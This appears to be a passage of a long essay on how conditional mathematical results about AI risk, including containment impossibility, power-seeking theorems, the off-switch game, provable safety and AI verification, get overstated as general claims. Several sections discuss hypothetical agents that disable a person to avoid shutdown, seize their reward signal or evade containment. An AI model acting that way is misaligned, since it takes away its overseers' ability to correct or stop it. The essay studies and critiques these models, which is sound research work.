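The paper's abstract claims only that *total* containment is impossible, but its title omits "total." The Max Planck Society went further in its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, announcing that the researchers had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI." The narrower result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, appears near the end of the release.

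Most of the coverage followed the first version. TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) reported that nobody could build an algorithm to control superintelligent AI. ScienceAlert asked whether people could control a superintelligence and answered "Almost definitely not." It correctly explained that people can determine whether some specific programs halt, but still concluded that AI is "not containable." The OECD's incident database logged the news as a "credible future hazard" in an AI-generated entry, *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021).

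The answer in the headline of Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) is "No," but Alfonseca said in the article, "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all."

Even that answer goes beyond the theorem, which is about predicting harm, because control doesn't always require prediction. A monitor that blocks an AI from sending any email doesn't have to predict what the AI would write. Iyad Rahwan, another of the researchers, told reporters that people might not know whether a containment algorithm was still analyzing a threat or had stopped to contain it. A time limit would solve that problem. If the algorithm hasn't approved the AI within a day, nobody runs the AI.

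A later opinion piece by Tamlyn Hunt, Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, claimed that "We now know there is no solution" to the control problem. Hunt relied on work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But what Yampolskiy told Hunt was weaker. He said that solutions would be probabilistic rather than airtight, and that research might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%. A passage in Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would refute.

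### Five kinds of impossibility

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts dozens of such results into five types. None of these types rules out safe AI in general.

| Type | What it rules out | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | One procedure that settles every case with certainty | Rice's theorem | Proofs about particular programs |
| Indistinguishability | Identifying a hidden cause when several causes would produce the same data | A person's choices can't reveal their preferences on their own, because the person may also plan badly | Identifying the cause with extra assumptions or other data |
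| Induction | Learning from experience without assuming anything about the world | "No free lunch" theorems: averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well | Learning in a world that has patterns |
| Trade-offs | Fully meeting several demands at once | Arrow's theorem: no way of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions | Relaxing one of the demands |
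| Intractability | Finding an answer with realistic time and memory | Shallow neural networks sometimes need exponentially more units than deep ones | Easier cases, approximations and better designs |

The no-free-lunch theorems show how strongly a result can depend on an averaging assumption. If every possible sequence of black and white swans is equally likely, seeing ten white swans gives no reason to expect the next one to be white. Real swans inherit their color, so the sequences are not equally likely, and past sightings can help predict the next swan's color.

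The most useful part of Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is a column that records whether each result has a proof and under what conditions. According to that column, there is no general proof that people can't switch off an intelligent agent. The result that nobody can fully explain an AI's decisions relies on treating an explanation as a mathematical proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch proofs of their own three new theorems.

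They list Yampolskiy's uncontrollability result as proved "under degenerate conditions." The proof concerns an agent that follows orders literally and receives a self-contradictory one, such as an order to disobey. As they point out, the same argument would show that nobody can control a human and that people can't control themselves.

They conclude that deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is true of a guarantee meant to cover every program, but we can completely guarantee what the one-line program above will print.

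### Testing the "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, that AI alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction." It offers five "pillars of impossibility," each supposedly enough on its own to prove alignment impossible.

One part of the argument is that safety can be hard to check. An AI can be defined to act safely whenever a formula with *m* true-or-false variables is true, and unsafely whenever it is false. This AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values. Checking this is *coNP-complete*, so a fast method that worked for every formula would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

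That result is correct and standard, but it concerns the hardest formulas. It is easy to see that "A is true or A is false, or B is true" always holds, even with a million more alternatives added with "or".

Yao argues that high-stakes systems need error rates of at most one in a billion, and that this requirement lies well inside the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. But the paper proves hardness only when the permitted error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables, so any fixed error rate falls outside the proof once the system is large enough. At 30 variables, 2⁻ᵐ is already less than one in a billion, and the proof no longer applies. At 29 variables it does apply, but a computer that checked one combination every microsecond would get through all 537 million or so in about nine minutes.

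This means that the theorem gives no reason to think that verifying large systems to a failure rate of one in a billion is hard, though it may be. Random testing is another option, because a system that failed on one input in a billion would have only a 5% chance of passing three billion random tests. However, the test inputs would have to resemble those the system receives in use, and an attacker would deliberately choose inputs unlike the tests.

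Yao anticipates the objection about worst cases and replies that a powerful AI would seek out the rare inputs on which safety fails. This justifies demanding safety on every input, but Yao's definition of perfect safety already does so. The hardness result is about the AIs that are hardest to check, and developers can choose designs that are easier to check. Someone could deliberately build an AI that is hard to check, perhaps with an encrypted back door, but a cautious checker would refuse to approve it.

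Yao also makes a geometric argument, claiming that safe neural networks have *measure zero*, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all possible parameter settings. In the proof, each network has a safety margin that changes continuously with its parameters, and a network is safe if its margin reaches a fixed minimum. But if a network's margin exceeds the minimum, continuity implies that all networks with sufficiently similar parameters are also safe, and together these networks take up volume. This contradicts the proof's requirement that there be an unsafe network arbitrarily close to every safe one.

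In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) met a looser safety threshold. This rarity matters little, because nobody picks networks at random. Training can produce a network that translates French, for example, even though random parameter settings almost never do.

### Proof as the only path

The opposite conclusion has a similar problem. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). Steve Omohundro is the researcher whose 2008 paper began the debate about power-seeking, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. Their plan has three steps:

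1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. AI systems turn these into *proof-carrying code*, which is ordinary software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification.
3. Computers, and eventually devices such as drones and DNA synthesizers, refuse to run any code without a valid proof.

People would keep control of the specifications and would not let the AI write the proof checker. The plan relies on the fact that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. One widely used checker is only 300 lines long.

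Undecidability doesn't rule out this plan, because the checker only has to decide whether the attached proof is valid, not whether an arbitrary program is safe. It can always check a proof, and it rejects any program without a valid one.

The argument that no other path exists is much weaker. It starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful and malicious AGI might find that way.

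If a finite machine with a complete description is safe, then a proof of its safety exists, because a long enough proof could go through every state. But nobody may have found that proof. When safety also depends on the world outside the machine, there may be no proof simply because the axioms leave something out. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how heavy the traffic will be can't prove that a bridge will stand, even though it may stand for a century.

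The paper's abstract describes proof as the only path that *guarantees* safe AGI, while its title calls proof the only path to controllable AGI. The title's claim is stronger, because an unproved system might still turn out to be controllable.

### A proof about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a broader research program that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that none will occur.

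In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that verifying an AI against a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. As with Russell's "provably beneficial" robots, the AI is guaranteed to be safe only if the assumptions hold.

Engineers who use verification today know this limit. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain design errors, but it couldn't guarantee the landing, since a parachute might tear or a transistor might fail. If half of all Mars missions failed and software caused a fifth of the failures, 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software.

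Proving safety is even harder in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to require a proof of safety before they operate, and AI systems to design only biological products that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, stripped-down cell, while a human body has tens of trillions of cells.

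Defenders answer that critics have picked the hardest version of the proposal. A narrower property, that a synthesizer won't make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, is far easier to specify. This is a fair defense of useful, limited guarantees, but not of the broader promise, because a proof about listed pathogens doesn't protect against unlisted ones.

The proof must also be about the machine that people use. Anyone can recheck a proof about a synthesizer's design, but someone has to inspect a particular synthesizer to find out whether it matches that design. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even see which program is running.

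Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating its numbers as real numbers would simplify the proof, but computers round their results, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ in the standard 64-bit format gives 10¹⁶. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree that neural networks are too hard to verify, so they want to replace them with conventional code. They expect no loss of performance, while Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can match machine learning on the tasks where machine learning is strongest.

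A better general argument for theorems that rest on imperfect assumptions is that they can still justify more confidence in a system's safety. If a theorem shows that a system is safe whenever some condition X holds, then the probability that the system is safe is at least the probability of X. Someone who was 60% confident that the system is safe, but on reflection is 95% confident in X, should become at least 95% confident that the system is safe. The theorem is useful because X may be much easier to investigate than safety itself.

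A result proved about idealized training may or may not hold for real training. Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce an error, and theorists often assume that each adjustment is infinitely small. Suppose the error is x², where *x* is a single parameter. With infinitely small steps, *x* always moves toward 0, where the error is lowest. With real steps of size *s*, each adjustment multiplies *x* by 1 − 2s. At s = 0.1, *x* still moves toward 0, shrinking by a fifth each time. At s = 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2, and the error grows without limit.

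The idealized theorem gave the wrong answer in this example. It needed a better condition, that *s* is between 0 and 1, which engineers can check before they start. This fix worked because somebody knew which condition to add. With a new kind of AI, nobody may have thought of the condition that matters, so theorems need experiments alongside them. Hatfield-Dodds similarly wants verification to be one part of a varied portfolio.

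### What the proofs of 123 libraries cover

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that no AI could yet verify code automatically at the scale they needed, but they expected that to change soon, and it did. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some of them to complete the proofs. By comparison, verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, had taken about 20 person-years.

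The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them, while a proof can cover them all. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker does the verification. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

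The properties proved are narrow and exact. For example, Anthropic reports a proof that single-threaded test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover other programs, larger inputs or other kinds of error.

| Part of the statement | What the proof doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| Single-threaded | Errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once |
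| Test programs | Other software that uses the library differently |
| For RISC-V chips | Versions of the library for other kinds of chip |
| Can't crash with a memory error | Wrong answers, leaked passwords and other failures |
| Up to a set size | Longer inputs |

The result still matters because attackers often exploit memory errors, but its limits show that the hard part of verification is shifting, as Kleppmann predicted, from finding proofs to choosing the right specification. Even a simple specification can omit a necessary requirement. If a programmer asks only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

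The proofs cover the libraries, not Claude, which is a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for a proof that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons." To state "never invents bioweapons" as exactly as the memory property, someone would have to define a bioweapon, including kinds nobody has yet imagined, and decide when an AI's answer to a biology question counts as inventing one.

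## How conditional results become general claims

The models in the earlier sections share little mathematics, but people overstated their results in similar ways. The table pairs each result with one public claim about it.

| Model | What the researchers assumed | What they showed or argued | What someone claimed | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbot | A user who updates perfectly, starts undecided and, in the worst cases, trusts the bot completely | Flattery makes simulated users more likely to become sure of a falsehood | Dominguez: a perfectly rational person ended up delusional every time | The rates, which never rose above about half |
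| Power-seeking | Optimal agents, and a larger set of options that contains a copy of the smaller one | Keeping options open is optimal for most ways of assigning the same rewards to states | Turner and colleagues, in their discussion: optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them | The special meaning of "most", and the fact that the model contains no people |
| Reward-seeking | Six conditions on the agent and its surroundings | The agent would probably seize its reward signal, and people would probably lose the contest for resources | Vice: AI "Will Eliminate Humanity" | The six conditions and the word "likely" |
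| Off switch | A robot unsure what a person wants, and a person who chooses rationally | Waiting for the person's decision is never worse than acting alone | Russell, in a newspaper: machines "will always defer to humans" | The rational person, and the robot's sound model of that person |
| Layoffs | Displaced workers spend less, and nobody makes up the difference | Competing firms automate more than is good for them as a group | The London Economic: "mathematical proof that AI will destroy the economy" | "If AI displaces human workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them" |
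| AI race | Cutting corners pays, whatever the rival does | Both sides cut corners, though both would prefer that neither did | Advocates of speed: the rival will race anyway, so slowing down only lets it win | "Unless the two sides can enforce an agreement" |
| Containment | A checker that must be right about every possible program | No such checker exists | Max Planck Society: "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI" | The word "every" |

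Each of these claims leaves out a condition that the original result depends on; none rests on an error in the mathematics. Leaving out a condition can make AI sound more dangerous or, as with Russell's "always", safer.

### Four changes of wording

The simplest change replaces "can" or "may" with "does" or "will". *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) graded causal statements on a seven-point scale to measure exaggeration in health news. At the top of the scale, "might increase cancer risk" ranks below "can increase", which ranks below "increases".

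Vice's first headline about the reward-seeking agent changed "likely" to "will." After DeepMind complained, the headline of Vice's follow-up article referred to a paper saying that AI "Could End Humanity", which is weaker than what the researchers had claimed. Neither headline included the conditions. BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind* (2022) added "soon", although the argument about a camera and a box has no time scale. The article itself quoted Cohen's tweet in full, including its opening condition.

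Another change turns "most reward functions" into "most AIs." Thorstad extends the example of the old lady to show why this is a mistake. Suppose a person could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping gets the highest value in only six of the 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes, so most of the possible value functions favor a crime. If robbery were the only alternative to helping, just one of the two assignments would favor a crime. Adding crimes to the list raises the share of value functions that favor a crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

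In this case, the shift from a limited claim to a general one began before there were any theorems. As Thorstad points out, when Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012, he already treated the usefulness of some things for many goals as "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Writers also describe simulated agents as if they were people. Dominguez opens with a man who spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, came to believe he had discovered a world-changing formula, and "was not a fragile person." A few paragraphs later, Dominguez introduces the model's user as "a perfectly rational person." The wording doesn't distinguish the real man from the user, which is a few lines of probability theory. Chandra and colleagues also begin with a real man, but they define their simulated user before reporting any results.

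Finally, a preprint gets presented as a proof by a famous university, sometimes the wrong one. In *Stanford Just Proved That ChatGPT Makes You Trust False Beliefs*, Freiberger credits Stanford with showing that even rational people develop delusional confidence, but that result comes from simulations led from MIT. According to the subheading, chatbots make users "50% more confident in false beliefs," which neither study found. The number seems to come from Stanford's finding that AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Fortune (2026) reported the Stanford work as a study of social sycophancy and quoted its lead author, Myra Cheng, as worrying that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. That worry is reasonable, but it has little to do with certainty about false facts.

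### Titles, press releases and posts

Researchers themselves turned some conditional results into general claims, often in their titles. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling*, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* and *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* are all present-tense sentences with no "if." The chatbot paper's abstract is more careful and limits the main finding with the words "in this model."

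Researchers can overstate a result even when the paper's title makes no claim, as Russell did with his theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*. Readers have little protection when researchers drop the conditions from their own results. They can check a newsletter's summary against the paper, but to check Russell's account of his own theorem, they have to work through the algebra.

The press offices were more careful than their reputation suggests. Oxford stated conditions at the start of its release on the reward-seeking agent, and Boston University did the same in its release on layoffs. Only the Max Planck Society led with a claim much stronger than the theorem.

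Three releases are too few to generalize from. Sumner and colleagues collected the 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't |
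|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes inferred from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Given these rates and the number of stories in each group, roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated news stories followed an exaggerated release, so journalists had added relatively little of the exaggeration on their own. The study can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may both be tempted to exaggerate some findings. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that causal overstatement in releases declined after this line of research began.

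The containment story fits the British pattern, since most journalists repeated the Max Planck Society's version. The newer claims spread by other routes, and a better press release would have come too late to prevent them. The London Economic announced its "mathematical proof" six weeks before Boston University issued a release, and the chatbot paper reached a mass audience through a thread on X. Preprints are public as soon as researchers post them, so someone with no connection to the work may be the first to summarize one for a large audience.

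### How readers take general statements

The four titles above are what linguists call *generics*, statements about a whole category that don't specify how many of its members they cover. They are normal in science. According to UC Santa Cruz (2019), DeJesus, Callanan, Solis and Gelman examined nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries. As an example, Callanan contrasted reporting how the young children in one study behaved with stating how all children of that age behave.

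The team also found that changes as small as replacing "were" with "are" or leaving out "some" affected how important readers judged a finding to be, according to a summary on TheScienceBreaker.

Generics are also hard to refute. One three-legged dog disproves "all dogs have four legs" but not "dogs have four legs." Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, add that people need very little evidence to accept a generic. A single agent that grabs resources therefore seems to confirm "AI agents seek power," while readers can treat any number of agents that accept shutdown as exceptions.

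Researchers may not notice how broadly others interpret their claims. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might." Participants rated how broadly it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people." Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower.

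Psychologists rated the same generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. When psychologists write a generic for their colleagues, the public may therefore read it more broadly than they meant it. AI researchers may instead read their own titles as broadly as laypeople do, since scientists from other fields, a group that included engineers, did not differ reliably from laypeople. That group was small, however.

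Peters and colleagues gave the same task to two chatbots. Both rated the generics as applying even more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.53. The researchers then asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic and 64% preferred "this study suggests," whereas ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time.

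This matters because many people now learn about research from AI-written summaries, such as the OECD's AI-generated entries on the chatbot and containment papers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts from leading science and medical journals. It counted a conclusion as broad if it was generic, used the present tense or recommended an action.

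Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. That number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those human experts wrote for doctors. The models differed widely, and summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

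None of these studies examined AI safety models, and their measures would fit such models badly. A present-tense summary of a drug trial generalizes beyond the patients in the trial, but a theorem is already general, so "no checker is right about every program" belongs in the present tense. Summaries of formal models go wrong mainly by omitting the conditions under which a result holds, and none of these studies counted such omissions. The studies make it plausible that similar omissions are common in writing about AI risk, but they give no rate for them.

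### Chameleon models

Economists have argued about this problem for longer. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, gives that name to models whose conclusions people apply to the real world without enough scrutiny, even though the models' assumptions have doubtful connections to it.

*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a passage from an earlier version that describes how a chameleon begins. Someone builds a "bookshelf model", with terms that seem to refer to real things and assumptions that aren't absurd enough to dismiss at once. The builder may want only to explore what follows from the assumptions. Then others start to write that the builder "shows that X", which is short for "shows that X follows from these assumptions", and some readers take X as a fact about the world. When a skeptic challenges the assumptions, defenders reply that every model simplifies and that this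 one is only a model. Once the challenge has passed, they go back to citing X.

Pfleiderer rejects several of the usual defenses, including appeals to mathematical elegance and to assumptions that are "standard in the literature." The most important for AI is the argument that all models deserve equal standing until someone conducts a definitive test. If Kovarik and colleagues are right that nobody can safely test a model of extinction, every such model would keep that standing indefinitely, including those with reassuring conclusions.

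Foss also mentions Pfleiderer's term "theoretical cherry picking", which means choosing assumptions to get a particular result. This is easy to do in the earlier example of two racing labs, where changing only the chance of disaster can make the best policy racing, an enforced agreement or mutual trust. An advocate of any of these policies can pick a percentage that favors it and then report that a model supports it.

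A 2019 exchange among AI researchers comes close to the chameleon pattern. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion article by Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. The discussion that followed, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, includes an older magazine interview in which Russell called LeCun's view "mathematically false." He said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that one sent to fetch coffee would kill someone who threatened it on the way.

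In the debate, Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. Russell answered that disabling the person is optimal "in the MDP as I defined it", meaning a particular Markov decision process. That was true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the interview. The robot in Russell's own off-switch game has a goal and also a reason to leave its switch alone, which contradicts the stronger claim. Russell used the same example to support both claims, though there is no sign that he meant to mislead anyone.

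### "Only a toy model"

Russell's small example still made the point he needed in the debate, and his critics dismissed it too quickly. Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off first. If the agent leaves the person alone, it gets 0.99 on average. If it can press a button that disables the person without losing any reward, it gets 1. The optimal agent presses the button, although nobody gave it an instinct for survival or a wish to dominate. This is a counterexample to the claim that a machine must have such drives before it will act against people, and it holds regardless of the facts about real robots.

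LeCun and Zador replied mainly by changing the example. If pressing the button brings a 2% chance of retaliation that stops the agent, its average reward falls to 0.98, and it leaves the person alone. If the designers subtract 0.05 for disabling someone, it gets 0.95 and again leaves the person alone. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, which is correct for this reward. These useful robustness checks show that Russell's conclusion holds only if pressing the button has almost no downside for the agent and its objective ignores harm to people. They don't support the original claim about drives, because in every version the agent's behavior depends on what it stands to gain or lose, not on instinct.

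The critics then made general claims with less support than Russell had for his. Zador guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are "close to a set of measure 0", meaning a vanishingly small share of them all. But Russell's example involved disabling one person, and Zador gave no way of weighting the scenarios. He made the same mistake as someone who reads "most reward functions" as "most AIs", but reached the opposite conclusion. LeCun made two universal claims, either of which a single counterexample would refute. He asserted that a machine built only to neutralize a rogue AI would win "every time" if it had similar computing resources, and that threats to humanity's existence have to be designed as threats.

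LeCun's best argument was that the example matters only if people are foolish enough to give a powerful machine a bad objective with no safeguards. Whether they are is an empirical question, and LeCun offered some evidence when he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun took it as proof that companies correct their mistakes. Both readings are fair. The case shows that the first step of Russell's mechanism happens in practice, but Facebook's software had no way to resist the correction, so we can't infer from it what would happen with a system that did.

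"It's only a toy model" is a good objection to a forecast or a percentage, such as the claim that the layoff model proves the economy will collapse. It is a bad objection to a counterexample, and an incomplete one to a claim about mechanism. For example, the simulations by Chandra and colleagues can't be used to estimate how many people chatbots delude, but they do separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, and researchers can look for that effect in real conversations. Rejecting the whole paper because its user is imaginary would mean discarding that result too.

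### Incentives without bad faith

People on both sides have sincere reasons to overstate results. A researcher who believes that AI may kill everyone will see a cautious title as a failure to warn. Proofs also carry an authority that informal arguments lack. Thorstad suggests that power-seeking theorems multiplied because informal arguments for the same conclusion had persuaded few skeptics, which puts pressure on researchers to reach that conclusion with the theorems.

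Writers who live by subscriptions can profit from alarm. The title of Dominguez's newsletter continues "And Nothing Being Done About It Will Work", although informing users greatly reduced the rate of delusion in the simulations. The free part of the article ends by offering a paid "playbook" of prompts and warning signs. A more sober outlet can also stretch a result toward its readers' interests. PPC Land, which covers the advertising business, described the simulations carefully. But it then wrote that they establish that what benefits advertisers is inseparable from what worries clinicians, although the model contains no advertisers.

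Exaggerating a press release may not increase its chance of news coverage. In each of the three categories that Sumner and colleagues studied, exaggerated releases were covered about seven percentage points more often than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For advice and causal claims, though, the data are also compatible with a gain of just over 20 points, so press officers who believe that exaggeration helps may be right.

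People also have reasons to dismiss toy models. LeCun worked for a company that would have had to change its products if Russell was right, and Russell was promoting a different way of building AI, but neither fact counts against their arguments. Engineers who add safeguards every day have good reason to find a robot without safeguards implausible, and anyone who examined every alarming toy model would have little time for other work.

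Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who moderated the debate, suggested that the disagreement may have arisen partly because LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. People who differ in their tolerance for risk can agree about every line of a model and still describe it to the public very differently.

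## Ways of stating assumptions that reduce misreading

Most of the papers whose results spread as general claims stated their conditions, but often in a discussion section, a footnote or the last paragraph. Conferences and critics have proposed several ways to keep conditions attached to results, and researchers have tested one experimentally.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has asked authors to complete a checklist since 2021. Dozens of researchers helped develop it (NeurIPS, 2021). Another large conference, ICML, later drew on it for its own guidelines, as did ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing.

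NeurIPS now rejects any paper that lacks its checklist. Authors have to state whether their abstract and introduction match the paper's scope, including its important assumptions. They also have to give all the assumptions behind each theorem and a complete proof. Under "limitations", they should point out strong assumptions and consider what would follow if those assumptions failed in practice.

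These rules cover the abstract but not the title, which is all that many people read. Authors also assess their own compliance, and their answers are useful only if a reviewer checks them. A similar form in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) has "yes" beside all six statements about theory, including the statement that the paper avoids gratuitous mathematics.

Reviewers mostly check the mathematics. NeurIPS tells reviewers of theory papers to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature. This approach is sensible in mathematics, where researchers may work for years under a shared assumption. But it is close to the "standard in the literature" defense that Pfleiderer rejects, and a paper can pass this review even if its assumptions are false for every real AI system.

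Limitations sections seem to be common already. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With only ten papers and one rater, the true share discussing limitations could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The sample also had no category for stylized models. One of the eight principles in Navaie's proposed code is that authors should keep a structured record of their uncertainties. In a separate audit, eight papers scored close to zero on that principle.

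### Conditions that are hard to drop

A condition is harder to remove when it is part of a sentence's subject. Journalists could easily quote Cohen's tweet about reward-seeking agents without its opening condition. The sentence "An advanced AI that cares only about its reward would probably seize control of it" still leaves out several assumptions, but a journalist would have to rewrite it to turn it into a claim about all AI.

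*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope and the evidence needed to check it. If nobody outside can examine the evidence, even in confidence, authors could mention the claim as context but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This proposal is for tests of real AI systems. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* similarly proposes levels of evidence and a checklist for studies of behavior such as deception.

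The same principle would suit formal models. For example, the 2016 race model could support a claim about how enmity might affect safety, but not an estimate of the percentage risk of disaster.

Technical terms can mislead even readers who know a model's scope. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticizes names such as "curiosity" and "fear" for parts of a program, because these words bring in everyday meanings that the researchers haven't argued for. "Catastrophic delusional spiral" has the same problem, because in the chatbot model it means that a user becomes nearly sure of a falsehood, whether or not any harm follows.

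Lipton and Steinhardt warn against *mathiness*, the economist Paul Romer's term for mixing mathematics and prose without making clear how the two relate. A paper may include a theorem that makes it look rigorous but doesn't support its main claim. Steinhardt gives one of his own papers as an example, and Lipton recalls an experienced colleague's advice that a draft needed more equations. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

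### Which assumptions matter

A complete list of assumptions doesn't tell a reader which ones to worry about. None of these checklists asks authors to label each assumption as an idealization, an empirical guess or a definition, although readers should treat the three differently. It makes sense to ask what happens without an idealization and to look for data on an empirical guess. A definition can't be false, but it may not match what a reader means by the word. For the layoff model, such a list might look like this:

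| Assumption | Kind | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Several identical firms share the market's revenue equally | Idealization | A single firm would bear the whole loss of demand, so it would not automate too much |
| Displaced workers recover only part of their income | Empirical guess | If they recover all of it, the problem disappears |
| Owners spend none of their profits in the market | Idealization | The problem shrinks as they spend more |
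| The AI supplier's income does not return to the market | Idealization | Untested in the paper |
| "Too much" automation means more than would maximize the firms' combined profits | Definition | If workers' income counts too, the best level of automation is lower still |

Stating the direction in which each idealization errs would also help. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their choice of one sector, one period and identical firms "conservative", meaning that the real problem is probably worse. But in the same discussion they say that a single period leaves out forces in both directions, since displaced workers may retrain and find new occupations over time. Stating a direction for each assumption would probably have exposed the conflict.

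The last column is a small *sensitivity analysis*, a test of how much a result changes when its assumptions do. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), which discusses the models governments used early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommends varying everything uncertain at the same time. One model forecast 510,000 British deaths if the government did nothing, and between 410,000 and 550,000 when the modelers varied just one input.

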